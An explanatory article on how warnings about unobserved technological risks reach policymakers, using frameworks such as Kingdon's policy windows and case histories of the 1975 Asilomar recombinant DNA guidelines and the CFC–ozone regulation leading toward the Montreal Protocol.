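# How speculative research on emerging technology risks has reached decision-makers

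## What is speculative risk research, and what counts as reaching a decision-maker?

Speculative risk research uses theory, models, scenarios or forecasts to argue that a technology could cause serious harm that nobody has yet observed. In 1974, for example, two chemists calculated that the gases in spray cans would thin the ozone layer, before anyone had measured such a loss. Since the middle of the twentieth century, governments, companies and research funders have received many such warnings, about nuclear weapons, engineered organisms, a warming climate and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these warnings led to rules or treaties. Many led to no action, and a few encouraged governments to build what the researchers feared.

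Research on a technology's risks is speculative when nobody can yet check its warnings against the harm itself. The term implies nothing about the quality of the evidence, and a warning may rest on sound chemistry and still be speculative. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) describes the same difficulty in experiments on how people would behave with technologies that do not exist yet. An ordinary experiment becomes a worse guide to behaviour as the world moves away from the conditions of the test. An experiment on a future technology doesn't match real conditions when it is published, and researchers can only hope that it will later.

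Some warnings are more speculative than others. *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, lists six features that would make a past effort resemble current work on AI risk: the problem is unlike earlier ones, leading scientists are not very worried, the prediction is complicated, the remedy is useful for little else, people get only one attempt, with little feedback, and they start at least fifteen years before they expect the event. Most famous warnings have only some of these.

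AI macrostrategy research examines what could happen as AI becomes more advanced, in what order, and which actions now would most affect the long-run outcome. One example is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought. It argues for preparing now for many neglected problems that very rapid AI progress could bring, beyond the familiar worry that AI systems will pursue goals their developers did not intend.

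*Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses "macrostrategy" for a loosely connected set of efforts to find new issues, rank them and work out what a good future would look like, though it acknowledges that the field has no agreed name. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* defines the field more narrowly, as the study of how to spend the next unit of money or effort to get good outcomes from AI. Only part of macrostrategy is speculative risk research, since some of it concerns opportunities. 80,000 Hours estimates that probably only dozens of people do dedicated, AI-relevant work in the field, and warns that their topics are abstract and often suggest no immediate policy.

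### Five levels of reach

A decision-maker is anyone who can bind others or commit large resources, such as a legislator, minister, regulator, treaty negotiator, research funder or head of a company. An intermediary is a person or body that brings research to decision-makers and restates it as something they can act on. A newspaper columnist may be an intermediary, but is not a decision-maker. A scientific assessment, an organised review in which experts judge the state of knowledge for decision-makers, can serve the same purpose as an intermediary on a larger scale.

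Saying that a warning "had influence" doesn't specify how far it got. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) treats agenda setting, adoption, implementation and evaluation as distinct phases, each with its own obstacles. Adding an earlier step, when somebody with power first hears of the problem, gives five levels of influence.

| Level | A warning gets this far when | Where to look for evidence |
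|---|---|---|
| Noticed | a decision-maker reads or hears it | letters, briefings, minutes |
| On the agenda | a body with power considers acting on it | hearings, commissions, draft bills |
| Adopted | that body passes a rule, signs a treaty or votes money | statutes, treaties, budgets |
| Carried out | officials and companies do what the decision requires | inspections, spending, permits |
| Effective | the harm shrinks, or never arrives, because of what they did | measurements, comparison with the likely alternative |

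Scholars of research use have built similar ladders. In *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001) surveyed 1,129 Canadian social scientists using a six-rung ladder that runs from sending results to practitioners up to seeing them applied. The main barrier was the first step, getting results to practitioners. The evidence is self-reported, and researchers are not neutral judges of their own influence. The ladder also ends at application, so a scholar whose advice did harm could still get the highest score.

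This has happened before. Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* warned of imminent global famine, and 80,000 Hours describes what several governments did afterwards. President Nixon signed a law creating a commission on population growth, which put the problem on the American agenda but did not by itself change anyone's behaviour. Many Indian states went much further and made sterilisation a condition of getting water, electricity, ration cards or medical care. These states adopted the policy and carried it out, but it could not be effective because the fears were wildly exaggerated, and it did great harm to the people subjected to it.

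Other issues stall earlier. School shootings in the United States regularly reach the policy agenda but seldom lead to changes in the law, partly because rival groups fill the debate with competing accounts of the problem. A law can also pass without being carried out. For example, a compute threshold is a legal trigger based on how much computation a developer uses to train an AI model. It is adopted when the law passes, but carried out only once developers above the threshold comply.

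### The linear model and its critics

The linear model is the assumption that scientific findings flow into policy by themselves once researchers have established them. People who hold it may mean that knowledge is enough for action, or that knowledge must come before action. Roger Pielke, a political scientist quoted in Public Radio East's *Are Scientists Naive About Politics* (2013), describes the second version, in which scientific agreement has to come first, then political consensus, then policy. In a related picture, an individual official starts with a question, searches for research, weighs it and applies it. According to the William T. Grant Foundation's *Learning More About How Research-Based Knowledge Gets Used*, Davies and Nutley criticise studies of research use for giving this picture too much weight.

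*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the clearest numbers against the model. It followed up 73 randomised trials that American city departments had run on their own letters and emails to residents. The cities later adopted 27% of the tested changes, including 30% of those that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had made no difference or had backfired. Experts had predicted 47% and 11% respectively. Whether the city already sent the letter was a better predictor, with adoption at 67% when the trial revised an existing letter and 12% when it introduced a new one. The paper's leading explanation is organisational inertia. The groups are small, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of evidence, and findings about reminder letters may not apply to catastrophic risks. But conditions favoured adoption, since the cities had taken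 part in the trials themselves and the changes were cheap.

Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, notes that climate science is much older than the science of ozone loss, yet governments moved far faster on ozone. The long scientific record on climate did not produce effective policy, whereas governments signed the ozone treaty without waiting for full scientific agreement, a year before the assessment that established a global decline in ozone.

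Research can influence officials without determining their decisions. Landry and colleagues distinguish three kinds of use. In instrumental use, a finding leads officials to a decision they would not otherwise have made. In conceptual use, it changes how they see a problem. In symbolic use, they cite it to justify a view they already hold. Carol Weiss argued in 1977 that officials turn to research mostly to understand a problem and less often to find a solution. Speculative work probably depends on conceptual use more than most research does, because nobody has experienced the problems it covers and someone has to describe them first.

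### Windows, events, experts and timing

The best-known explanation of why some warnings succeed comes from a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon. He described three streams that run through politics more or less independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should deal with. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, and the ones that look workable survive. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the public mood. A policy window is the short period when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and political will coincide. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, add that "policy entrepreneurs" exploit these windows, spending their own time and resources to tie a favoured solution to a current problem. A researcher who has a warning but no proposal supplies only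 one of the three elements, and there is rarely time to develop the others once the window is open.

Signé also describes a later refinement that splits the window into an agenda window, which produces a proposal, and a decision window, in which vetoes and party numbers help determine whether the proposal becomes law. This helps explain why so many issues get a hearing but never lead to legislation.

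Kingdon's scheme is easy to apply too loosely. After any law has passed, a historian can find a problem, a proposal and some political will, and call the coincidence a window. The idea explains something only when the historian has evidence of the window apart from the law itself, such as a change of government, and also looks at windows that closed without action.

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem, such as an accident or a striking discovery. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter definition from Thomas Birkland, under which the event must be rare and sudden, must do harm or reveal that harm is possible, and must become known to the public and to policymakers at almost the same time. Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will matter. The Exxon Valdez oil spill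 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but many disasters produce a burst of coverage and no new policy. For speculative risks, where the technology has not yet hurt anyone, a near miss or an alarming demonstration can still reveal that harm is possible. Slow harms can also reach the agenda without a focusing event. COVID-19 dominated Congress even though, as DeLeo and colleagues point out, it was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts.

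In *Introduction*, Haas (1992) defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy aim. His definition doesn't require the shared beliefs to be true. Governments turn to such networks when they are uncertain about how a process works and what would follow from intervening in it. Haas expects the networks to have more influence when officials are regulating an area for the first time and hold no firm views, which is the usual situation with a new technology. The influence lasts if members take up posts in advisory and regulatory bodies, but the distribution of power among states still limits what any network of experts can achieve.

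David Collingridge described the control dilemma, drawing on cases such as nuclear power, pollution and the car. A technology is easiest to steer when least is known about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, companies and users have a stake in the technology and resist change. Rahwan and colleagues see two possible responses: keep regulation flexible enough to follow the evidence, or try to predict the effects early. Speculative risk research attempts early prediction. It arrives while the technology is still easy to steer, but so little is known about the effects at that stage that decision-makers have reasonable grounds to doubt it.

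*Social Control of Technological Risks* shows from experience that societies can sometimes control technology, contrary to the most extreme reading of the dilemma. Industrial countries have cut many kinds of pollution and made flying very safe. Control has worked better where a new technology does harm through a familiar mechanism, where engineers can build precautions into equipment and routines, and where the danger lies in research rather than in a product already on sale. The danger from early gene splicing lay in research, and federal rules followed within five years. Funders can likewise influence dual-use research, whose results can be used for good or harm, by attaching conditions to grants. Control has worked less well for newly discovered mechanisms, for risks that depend on how people and governments react, and for broad capabilities that are hard to define.

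### Testing a claim of influence

Suppose a government passes a rule five years after a paper recommended it. The paper may have caused the rule, an accident may have prompted both the paper and the rule, or officials may have had the same idea independently. Haas calls the methods for telling these explanations apart "straightforward but painstaking".

Tracing influence starts with dated documents, which show whether the research came before the decision, whether it reached the right office, and whether the final text repeats something distinctive from it. A shared unusual figure or definition is better evidence than a shared conclusion, which two groups could easily reach separately. The next source is testimony from the decision-makers, who know what they read and which options they rejected. But they may cite research to justify a choice they made for other reasons, so a private note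 from the time deserves more trust than a memoir.

The next step is to consider rival explanations, such as commercial interest, an election or a recent disaster. Haas recommends comparing countries where an expert network was active with countries where it was not, and comparing policy before and after the network appeared. The result is an estimate of counterfactual influence, the difference a piece of research made compared with what would have happened without it. Often the estimate will be that research brought a decision forward by some years.

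Rahwan and colleagues write that experiments on how self-driving cars should behave in unavoidable crashes, including their own, informed policy recommendations and later legislation. They also report that ethicists and transport experts were already discussing such dilemmas before the experiments began, which is a reason to credit the experiments with less. Companies, and sometimes policymakers, do not disclose how they use such research, they add. Earlier activity also limits what can be credited to Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*. India had run a national family planning programme since 1952, sixteen years before the book, so Ehrlich cannot have started it, though how far he hardened it is a separate question.

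Studying only the warnings that worked can also mislead badly. The famous treaties, for example, had good science and energetic advocates behind them, but failed warnings may have had both too. In the city trials, cities adopted twenty changes, ten of which had clearly worked. Someone who looked only at those ten could conclude that evidence drives policy, but another 23 changes had worked just as clearly and no city adopted them.

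No complete record of historical warnings is available, and the gaps are not random. Warnings that everyone ignored and that proved wrong leave little trace, while those that governments acted on in time can look like false alarms because the harm never came. AI Impacts points out that if few early efforts against speculative risks succeeded, either few people tried or most of them failed, and only frequent failure would be grounds for pessimism about work on AI risk. Its collection has four entries, all about nuclear weapons and three of them the work of one physicist, which is far too few to estimate a success rate.

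## How did a worry about gene splicing become federal rules within five years?

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Using enzymes that cut DNA at particular points, they could splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their chromosome. They then put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copied the foreign gene whenever it divided. This process, called gene cloning, gave biologists enough of the gene to study and raised the prospect of bacteria that make human hormones such as insulin.

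The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, or *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to clone genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. If bacteria carrying those genes escaped and settled in people's intestines, they might spread cancer through the population. Other scientists later worried about gut bacteria that resisted antibiotics or produced botulinum toxin. Nobody had seen any of this happen or knew how to estimate the odds.

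### From a phone call to a moratorium

Mertz described her plan in June 1971 during a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg on 28 June to object. Pollack was 31 and had no authority over Berg, who controlled what happened in his own laboratory. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) reports that Berg dismissed the objection at first, then talked it over with colleagues and friends and abandoned the experiment a few months later. Mertz also had doubts, which *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces partly to an undergraduate class on the social dangers of genetic engineering. The paper reports that she told Berg she would not go on.

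Berg also asked Pollack to help him organise a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses. About 100 scientists met in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and found no case in which a known virus had caused human cancer. Fredrickson, who became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1975, wrote the most detailed account of these years, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). He notes that two federal funders, the National Science Foundation and the National Cancer Institute, paid for the meeting. Officials who controlled research money were therefore following the subject before anyone proposed a rule.

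Meanwhile, the technique had become easy. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague found that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts, so any two pieces cut with it will join. In June 1973 the biochemist Herbert Boyer described what the enzyme could do at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of informal summer meetings for researchers. "Now we can combine any DNA," someone called out. Two worried listeners went to the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, who set aside time the next morning. In about half an hour, the scientists who had not yet left voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences asking for a committee on the hazards. A smaller majority voted to publish the letter.

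The Academy advises the government and could not forbid an experiment, but it could lend its name. Its president appointed a committee and, at Singer's suggestion, chose Berg, whose own experiment had started the worry, to chair it.

In July 1974 Berg's committee asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-making abilities they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee also called for an international conference and asked the director of the NIH, the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee to write guidelines.

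This moratorium had no legal force, but Grace (2015) found in *The Asilomar Conference* that everyone observed it, even scientists who thought it mistaken. The evaluation was based partly on interviews with Berg and another organiser, David Baltimore. The signatories were among the country's best-known molecular biologists, and they had kept the list of experiments short partly so that others would accept it.

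### Asilomar, February 1975

The conference brought about 150 people to Asilomar for three and a half days. Berg chose the guests, nearly all of them molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and sixteen journalists. The journalists agreed to publish nothing until the conference ended. Baltimore told the opening session that if the people in the room could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

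For two days the scientists seemed unlikely to agree. Specialists in plasmids, viruses and animal cells each suspected that outsiders would restrict their work. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, argued for "biological containment", which meant engineering bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that work could resume without relying on walls and air filters alone. On the last evening a panel of lawyers described who could sue whom if a laboratory worker fell ill, and suggested that the secretary of labour might write the rules. Berg told Grace that this session changed the outcome because it convinced people that they could not go home without a recommendation.

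The organisers wrote a statement overnight. They had meant to avoid a vote because they expected to lose, but Brenner forced one, and the conference agreed overwhelmingly that work should resume with safeguards. When Berg put the whole statement to a show of hands, only four or five people opposed it. The opponents included James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, and Stanley Cohen of Stanford, who had developed gene cloning with Boyer.

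Watson and Cohen had both signed the 1974 call for a moratorium. Watson now wanted it lifted without the categorical restrictions that one working group had proposed, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Lederberg feared that recommendations would become legislation. Cohen objected to approving a text whose final wording he had not seen, and later complained of a "steam roller" that had left people afraid to speak. He also had an interest in the matter, since Stanford had applied for a patent on the technique three months earlier. But the organisers did edit the statement again after the vote, and some participants disliked the changes, which gives his complaint about procedure some support.

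Some scientists wanted more caution. Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, wrote a one-person minority report arguing that nobody should splice animal virus DNA until biologists had developed safer vectors (the plasmids or viruses that carry spliced DNA into a cell). A day later, his working group endorsed both physical and biological containment for such experiments.

The NIH's new advisory committee first met the day after the conference closed and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for every federally funded laboratory. The scientists at Asilomar had no power to enforce the statement on others, but the NIH could make compliance a condition of its funding without a new law.

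### How the guidelines worked

The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976, five years after Pollack's call. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) explains that the guidelines ranked experiments by estimated hazard and matched the ranks with two kinds of containment. Physical containment ranged from P1, the least restrictive, to P4, a maximum-security laboratory. Biological containment meant using strains of bacteria or viruses that were unlikely to spread to people. A disabled strain of *E. coli*, for example, might need a nutrient available only in the laboratory. The guidelines also banned a few experiments.

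The ranking involved much guesswork. At Asilomar, one group had put "shotgun" experiments, which clone fragments from an animal's entire genome, in the highest class of hazard. The group was most suspicious of mammalian DNA because it thought this DNA was more likely to contain something harmful to humans. Fredrickson calls the resulting scheme arbitrary. He says the underlying problem was that only the restricted experiments could show whether the restrictions were necessary.

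The NIH started with strict rules and planned to relax them. Singer wrote in 1977 that containment should begin high, change only in response to relevant new information, and be reviewed at least once a year. That same year, a conference at Falmouth concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* posed no serious risk of causing epidemics, and at the end of 1978 the NIH made its first substantial cuts to the rules. By 2010 it had amended them nearly thirty times. Berg and Singer reported in 1995 that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and that good high schools taught the technique. The NIH's approach was a practical answer to the control dilemma because it acted early, when it knew little, through rules it could loosen without going back to Congress.

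The NIH enforced the guidelines by contract. It initially made institutions sign an agreement to comply, and an institution that broke the guidelines could lose its NIH grants. A company that took no NIH money could legally ignore the guidelines, but Baltimore told Grace that everyone in industry obeyed them anyway. Grace concludes that companies were more careful than most universities because they had more money for safety and strong reasons to avoid a scandal.

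However, some scientists and companies broke the rules or tried to avoid them. Yi describes a breach during the race to clone the insulin gene at the University of California, San Francisco, in an academic laboratory that was bound by the guidelines. Scheffler found that Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and co-founder of the company Biogen, took his gene-cloning experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory because he feared local rules in Massachusetts would delay him. In California, the company Cetus set up in a neighbouring town to avoid regulation. When that town passed rules too, Cetus stayed and hoped nobody would enforce them.

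### Cambridge and Congress

The scientists at Asilomar discussed how to do the research safely, but not who else should have a say in it. Science for the People, a left-wing group that included molecular biologists, had sent them an open letter insisting on public participation, but the conference never formally debated it.

The question came up again in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory for gene splicing and advertised a public meeting about it in a local newspaper's classified pages, but the advertisement did not mention recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists objected and invited a city councillor to listen to the internal debate. In June 1976, the month the NIH issued its guidelines, a cover story on "Biohazards at Harvard" reached Mayor Alfred Vellucci.

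Vellucci had built a career on fighting the university, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. But he also asked questions that the national discussion had left out, about sewers, ventilation and why anyone would do this work in one of the country's most densely populated cities. The guidelines treated hazard as a matter between a researcher and a funder. Massachusetts cities have broad powers over threats to public health, so the council had authority that neither the Academy nor the scientists had. The council imposed a three-month moratorium on the work and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor.

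In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research go ahead under conditions stricter than the NIH's, and the council made them law. The city banned P4 work, required strict compliance with the NIH guidelines and set up its own committee to oversee the universities. Baltimore, who had helped write the Asilomar statement, wrote to MIT's provost that "We need to be cloning now" and protested that the city now forbade work the NIH allowed.

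The board neither rejected science nor panicked, but it declared the philosophical questions about genetic engineering outside its remit. Its rules lasted, partly because companies came to want them. When Biogen was looking for an American site in 1980, one of its executives argued for Cambridge because the dispute there was settled, while neighbouring towns were unpredictable. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had passed rules on recombinant DNA.

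Congress drafted bills to govern laboratory research and debated them at length, but they led to no federal regulation of the technique, even for the private companies outside the NIH's authority. Scientists worked against the bills. Singer wrote in 1976 that "we are all trying to stop any interest in legislation", which she thought would be inflexible. Berg believes that the prospect of commercial products finally ended interest in a ban. The evidence from Falmouth that the main fear was unfounded must also have helped, and it is hard to say which of these mattered most.

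On the five levels of reach, the warning got as far as adoption and was mostly carried out, but by a funding agency and some city councils, never by Congress. The documents leave little doubt that the warning led to the rules, since the NIH committee adopted the scientists' own text within a day. It is less clear what would have happened without the warning. The NIH had created a biohazards committee for its own laboratories in 1972, and Lewis had persuaded it to make outside researchers sign a safety agreement before they received his hybrid viruses. Some precautions would probably have been applied to gene splicing anyway, though later, and perhaps only after companies had come to depend on it.

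### Would the precautions have worked?

The feared hazards turned out to be, in Grace's words, "close to non-existent". Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without a documented danger to public health. So the rules cannot have been effective at reducing harm, because there was almost none to reduce.

The warning may still have been reasonable. Berg recalls that his committee members privately expected little or no risk, but that none of them could say it was zero. A small chance of an epidemic can justify a pause of some months. The Harvard bacteriologist Bernard Davis disagreed as early as September 1974, arguing that gut bacteria must be recombining with foreign DNA all the time and that any combination with an advantage would already be widespread. He thought only laboratory workers were in danger. Biologists now know that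 microbes constantly take up foreign DNA, and many of Berg's colleagues say he should have known better, but in 1974 nobody had confirmed this inference. Grace found no argument for safety strong enough that the scientists clearly should have accepted it, and no sign that they came close to a disaster.

She also asks what would have happened if the danger had been real, and answers that it depends on how severe the danger was. Suppose a dangerous organism would escape about once a month, and the precautions halved that rate. They would halve the harm from an organism that causes a stomach ache, but would delay the escape of one that destroys civilisation by only about a month. Containment of the sort the NIH required would therefore have helped with moderate hazards but might have made almost no difference to extreme ones.

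The disabled bacteria also offered less protection than their designers thought. The easiest way to disable a strain is to delete a gene it needs to make some nutrient. But wild *E. coli* in sewers and intestines still make that nutrient and release it when they burst. The geneticist George Church told Grace that he and his colleagues had tested this by breaking open wild bacteria beside disabled ones, and that the disabled ones survived.

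Grace is least sure whether the scientists would have stopped if the evidence had looked worse. They observed a moratorium and ruled out some experiments, which is more than most professions have done. But they badly wanted to resume work and avoid regulation, and some opposed any restriction on research as a matter of principle. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that colleagues considered their own experiments safe and other people's doubtful. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worry if the experiment had been his own.

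The clearest benefit of the guidelines had little to do with gene splicing. Biochemists had begun working with microbes without training in how to handle them, sucking cultures into pipettes by mouth and pouring gallons of live bacteria down the sink. The guidelines forced them to learn safer habits, which also protected them from natural pathogens.

### What the organisers left out

Baltimore announced at the opening session that the conference would not discuss genetic engineering of humans or biological weapons, although he called recombinant DNA possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare. The plasmid working group had just written that military uses might be the greatest hazard, and it wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against them. According to Cobb, participants in the last session repeatedly tried to add a sentence about experiments that nobody should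 ever do. Berg and Baltimore resisted, and Berg eventually offered a weaker version, which said that some experiments should not go ahead with the containment then available.

The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the Cambridge review board and later wrote a history of the controversy, complained that the conference participants had considered only experiments they wanted to do and had ignored commercial uses and misuse. Later critics object to the whole arrangement. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) summarizes their arguments and cites Ben Hurlbut's view that the public should shape a technology according to a shared idea of the public good, and that at Asilomar the people who stood to gain from the technology decided what counted as a problem.

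The organisers had several replies. Berg and Singer wrote that there was too little time and that it was premature to debate such speculative and distant uses. Baltimore said that scientists had no special standing to settle moral questions for everyone else. Berg added that the organisers had no control over germ warfare. Berg and Baltimore also credit the conference's success to its narrow agenda, because specialists could agree on how to contain a bacterium but would not have agreed about eugenics.

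That last reply persuasively explains why the meeting produced a text, but it doesn't show that the organisers picked the right danger, and they seem to have misjudged the danger of weapons. The Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme, known as FERMENT, to develop weapons with recombinant DNA. Conditions on NIH grants could not have affected it. A stronger statement from Asilomar probably would not have stopped it either, since the Soviet Union kept developing such weapons despite signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans them. Baltimore later raised the matter with the American arms control agency, and in 1980 the treaty's members agreed that it covered weapons made by gene splicing, but rules for research that others could misuse came much later.

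### The 2025 meeting

In 2000, many of the original organisers returned to Asilomar with ethicists, lawyers and historians, and they agreed that the 1975 model was no longer suitable. Views on biotechnology had become polarised, and commercial interests had compromised scientists as judges of their own work. The dispute over genetically modified food had also shown that assurances about containment did not satisfy the public.

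The organisers of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting in February 2025 tried to correct for this by inviting about 300 people, including artists, social scientists and members of Indigenous organisations, and by putting weapons on the agenda. Civil society groups still issued a statement disputing the democratic legitimacy of anything the meeting might propose, according to GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025).

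The meeting reached no joint conclusion. After three months of drafting, participants published 27 separate "entreaties", each supported by at least a tenth of attendees. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, one condemns the development, stockpiling and use of biological weapons. Another deals with engineered organisms deliberately released into soil or water, where containment in the 1975 sense cannot apply. A third suggests graded access to AI models used in biology, by analogy with the levels of laboratory containment.

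Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) contrasts the promise of 1975 with the entreaty of 2025. The scientists of 1975 made a promise about their own conduct, which the NIH could turn into a rule, while an entreaty asks somebody else to act and doesn't commit the people making it to anything. This description is fair, but the promise worked because the NIH paid for most of the research, had a committee ready and needed a text, and because the field was small. The virologist Michael Imperiale, interviewed in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), points out that so few people did this work in 1975 that a meeting could keep it more or less under control. The tools are now cheap and widespread, and he finds it hard to imagine a meeting like that happening again.

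## Why did a 1974 calculation about spray cans lead to a treaty?

In June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a warning that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer. Factories had been making CFCs for decades for use in refrigerators, plastic foam, electronics cleaning and hairspray cans. Nobody was yet selling anything made with gene splicing when biologists called for a pause in it a month later, but CFCs were established products that research funders could not restrict by attaching conditions to grants. Yet in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve production of the main CFCs, before anyone had shown that the ozone layer was thinning over the places where most people live.

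### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. About 90% of it lies more than six miles up, mostly in the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage DNA and cause skin cancer.

Molina and Rowland combined two results from research done for other purposes. James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, had built a detector that could pick up traces of CFCs, and in the early 1970s he found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. He thought they were harmless, as Haas (1992) notes in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying exhaust from NASA rockets, worked out that chlorine in the stratosphere could destroy ozone for decades. They knew of no large source of chlorine at that height, but Molina and Rowland identified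 CFCs as one.

CFC molecules are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and rain does not wash them out. They drift slowly up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each free chlorine atom (Cl) then goes through two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the ClO collides with a loose oxygen atom. The two oxygen atoms pair up, and the chlorine is free to start again. Chlorine is a catalyst, which means the reactions do not use it up, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Some CFCs also last more than a century in the atmosphere, so the damage would continue long after factories stopped making them.

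In 1974 nobody had observed damage to the ozone layer, and the evidence was still thin when governments signed the treaty. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, described the gaps to the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*. Thirty years of measurements showed no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. Computer models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing levels of emissions. Instruments on the ground had recorded a decrease in ultraviolet light, although ozone loss would be expected to increase it.

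### From supersonic aircraft to spray cans

American officials had already heard that human activity could damage the ozone layer. In 1970 and 1971 Halstead Harrison and Harold Johnston warned that nitrogen oxides in the exhaust of a planned fleet of supersonic airliners would destroy ozone. A large government study reported in 1975 that the threat was real, and that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone about six times as efficiently. Congress had already stopped funding the American airliner in 1971, although *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), written by participants in the later effort to replace CFCs, credits the study with helping to end American plans for the aircraft. The study probably did more for the case against CFCs, since it gave Molina and Rowland official support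 within a year of their paper.

Their warning received little publicity until they took it to a national chemistry conference in September 1974. They also held a press conference, where they said a 10% loss of ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and called for a boycott of CFC sprays and a ban on them. One industry magazine suggested the two chemists were Soviet agents. DuPont, which had more than half of American CFC production capacity, asked Congress to wait two or three years for better research, and pledged to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat.

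Consumer companies moved before the government did. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would drop CFCs from its sprays (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). Other large brands followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned the sprays. By the time federal agencies banned all non-essential uses of CFCs in aerosols in 1978, almost every American company had switched to pumps, roll-ons or other propellants such as butane. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands also passed bans, but the rest of Europe went on using CFC sprays.

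Within four years, the country that made the most CFCs had a law restricting them, based on a warning about harm that no one had observed. But the law covered only their use as spray-can propellants, which people could give up at almost no cost because the alternatives were cheaper.

### Shifting estimates and a treaty without limits

Regulating CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam was harder. In 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences had predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16%, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend its rules to these uses and eventually to ban CFCs altogether. DuPont helped to organise a lobby group against the plan, but the lobbying was hardly necessary, because public interest had faded once the spray cans were gone and the new Reagan administration was unsympathetic. In new reports in 1982 and 1983, the Academy estimated a loss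 of 2 to 4%.

The estimates changed because the models were complicated and incomplete. Haas counts at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 light-driven processes in the stratosphere, and most models included about 150 or fewer of these. The results also depended heavily on guesses about sales. The predicted effects on public health were 90% greater if CFC emissions grew by 2.5% a year than if they grew by 1.2%. None of the revisions cast doubt on the chlorine cycle, but supporters of regulation had argued from the size of the predicted ozone loss, and their case weakened when the estimates fell.

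There were also too many assessments. Robert Watson, a leading figure in the ozone assessments, counted six in the early 1980s, from bodies including NASA, the European Community and the British government. He told Reiner Grundmann, who quotes him in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (2002), that industry looked at their differences and not at what they had in common. Watson therefore worked towards a single international report. Starting in 1984, about 150 scientists from many countries spent more than a year on *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, which filled three volumes and nearly 1,100 pages. NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) led the work with the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations Environment Programme, the European Commission and others. Governments later modelled the international climate panel on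 the ozone assessments.

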